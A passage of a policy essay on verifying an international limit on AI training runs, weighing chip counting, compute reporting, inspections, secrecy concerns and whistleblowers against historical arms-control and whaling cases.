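Scher and colleagues doubt that a large data centre could hide its power lines underground, as Iraq's plant at Tarmiya did, because burying them would take a long time and satellites could see the digging. They are probably right about the satellites. But analysts overlooked Tarmiya partly because they were not looking for calutrons, and analysts monitoring AI limits could make a similar mistake if they looked only for the latest chips in the largest buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten's study leaves out consumer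 graphics chips, so it does not show whether a violator could use them.

Counting chips could also lead to false accusations, as the gaps in Iraq's weapons records did before the 2003 invasion. Chips break and their owners throw them away, which could leave similar gaps. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, governments would count a broken chip as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. This would be tedious, but Iraq might have avoided much suspicion if inspectors had certified the destruction of the weapons it destroyed in secret.

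### False reports of training runs

An AI limit would probably rely on companies and governments to report their own training runs, much as the whaling convention relied on catch reports. Nobody could check a Soviet report once the crew had cut up the whale. But inspectors can repeat part of a training run's calculations and see whether they get the result the company reported.

Inspectors could also compare the report with other records. AI Frontiers suggests requiring the main chip producers to hand over production and sales figures, which inspectors would check against the computing power each country had declared. A company that left a training run out of its report would have to explain the electricity its chips had used, just as Soviet officials had to explain the oil from unreported whales.

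Repeating a declared calculation proves that it took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. Similarly, Soviet catch reports for sperm whales could give nearly the right total and still hide thousands of females. AI inspectors would therefore need to account for nearly all of the time each chip was running. They would also need a rule for adding up work that a developer had split among several companies or countries. Daley treats this as a separate problem from finding a hidden cluster.

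### The checks in the proposed agreement

Scher and colleagues expect the parties to distrust one another, so verification takes up much of their draft. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would submit the code, the data and an estimate of the compute in advance. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and give written approval before the run could start. The whaling convention relied on each country's own inspectors, but at least one inspector at each of these runs would come from a rival country.

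The draft would also require governments to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities within 120 days. Governments would give inspectors a register of these clusters and update it at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at the rate in the example above. Scher and colleagues assume a faster rate and calculate two years.

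Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making chips. If inspectors could not confirm what the chips at a site were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

The rule on clusters partly answers R Street's objection because, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, it does not depend on purpose. An undeclared cluster of 1,000 H100s would violate the agreement whatever its owner used it for.

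Inspectors would still have to find the cluster. Scher and colleagues think it would be easy to find 100,000 chips in one place and probably fairly easy to find 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Since 1,000 chips could exceed their training limit in a month, inspectors might well miss some runs that the agreement forbids.

A government that secretly went slightly over the limit would gain little, because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. To get well ahead of existing models, it would need either a much larger training run, which would be easier to detect, or better training methods.

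The procedure for inspecting suspected sites is a more serious weakness. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after an executive council approved the inspection by consensus. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could block a complaint about biological weapons in the Security Council.

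Scher and colleagues propose that both countries continue their own intelligence work, which might reveal a hidden site but would not give inspectors access to it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, say that governments tend not to demand such inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. They propose that unusual computing activity automatically trigger an inspection. Other governments would then not have to make an accusation, although the host could still refuse to open the site.

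### Daley's objections

Daley favours some monitoring, but thinks that solving one verification problem can make another worse. He considers a less restrictive agreement, in which the United States and China could keep training large models if each declared its runs in advance and let the other monitor them.

One of his objections is that a fixed limit becomes less useful as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. Over the same period, the two trends together would reduce the power needed for the 29-day run from 140 megawatts to about 0.2. When the treaty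 was signed, a prohibited run would have been as visible as the Krasnoyarsk radar, but an equally capable model could soon be trained in an ordinary building. Daley also points out that a model may gain new abilities by doing more computation when it answers a question, without another training run.

Scher and colleagues would deal with this by also restricting research into more efficient training. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff between them. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and track where they work. But Scher and colleagues accept that a small group with ordinary computers might escape notice. This part of their proposed agreement has the same problem as the Biological Weapons Convention, since the forbidden work could take place in almost any laboratory. The British draft of that convention also banned research, but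 without inspectors nobody could have enforced the ban.

Daley is also concerned that monitoring could expose secrets. To check a training run, monitors might need to know how many chips a country has, how they are connected and how heavily their owners use them. The same information could show how quickly the country could increase its computing power and which sites do military work. AI makes this worse because it can help a rival extract secrets from records that seemed harmless when inspectors collected them. A worried government will provide less information, which leaves the other side less certain and more likely to demand greater access.

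AI Frontiers replies that governments can already steal AI companies' secrets easily, so inspectors would add little to the losses. This is plausible for commercial methods, but less so for military data centres. Daley would design each check to reveal whether a run complied with the agreement and as little else as possible, and would let the inspected side see exactly what information left the site. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government.

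Opponents of a treaty could use any remaining doubt against it. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not technical calculations. The negotiations failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to tell apart from earthquakes. An AI agreement could make a similar compromise by covering only training runs large enough to detect reliably.

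Finally, Daley argues that a system that detects a forbidden training run after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". The Soviet Union could demolish its radar, and UN inspectors could destroy Iraq's remaining nuclear facilities, but inspectors could never be sure they had found every copy of a model.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would give a government accused of a violation five days to explain itself, and another 24 hours to admit inspectors if the council approved a visit. If the council decided immediately, inspectors could still interrupt a 29-day run that another government had noticed within the first three weeks, but they would be too late for a seven-hour run at a large declared site. Daley therefore wants chips to produce reliable records during training. This would help at declared sites but not at a hidden cluster, whose owner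 would not share the records.

### Whistleblowers

Insiders supplied much of the evidence in the historical cases, but usually late. Pasechnik defected from Biopreparat 14 years after the biological weapons treaty took effect, the engineer who described Iraq's calutrons fled after the Gulf War, and Tormosov's whaling records came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Such delays would be more damaging under an AI limit. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 people know about a secret project and that each independently has a one in a thousand chance of reporting it each year. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 26 per cent over one year and 78 per cent over five, but only about 2.4 per cent over a training run of 29 days. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to reveal a violation while the government is collecting chips and building the site, which would take much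 longer than the run.

More people might recognise an AI violation than recognised the one at Biopreparat, where few employees had clearance to know what their work was for. Under the rules that Scher and colleagues propose, an electrician who knew that the government had failed to declare a large cluster could recognise the violation without knowing what the cluster was for. A forbidden run at a declared data centre would be easier to hide from most of the staff. If AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project will also need fewer people, so fewer will be able to report it.

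The draft would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and their families, cancel any contract requiring their silence, and provide confidential ways to report. Other countries would offer them asylum and help them travel safely. Asylum is probably the most useful protection, because a government that is secretly breaking the treaty is unlikely to protect the people who expose it. Scher and colleagues also consider paying whistleblowers, but note that this could look like bribing citizens to betray their country.

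Governments would probably sign an agreement to limit AI only if fear of AI were widespread. In that case, some of the people working on a secret project would likely share that fear. Soviet biologists objected to their country's illegal whaling, but they had no safe way to tell the International Whaling Commission.

Inside sources can also be wrong, as Curveball was about Iraq's mobile germ laboratories, or be ignored, as Hussein Kamel was when he said Iraq had destroyed its weapons. Inspectors should therefore check a whistleblower's report before any government acts on it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, they could inspect a suspected site only if both the United States and China agreed.
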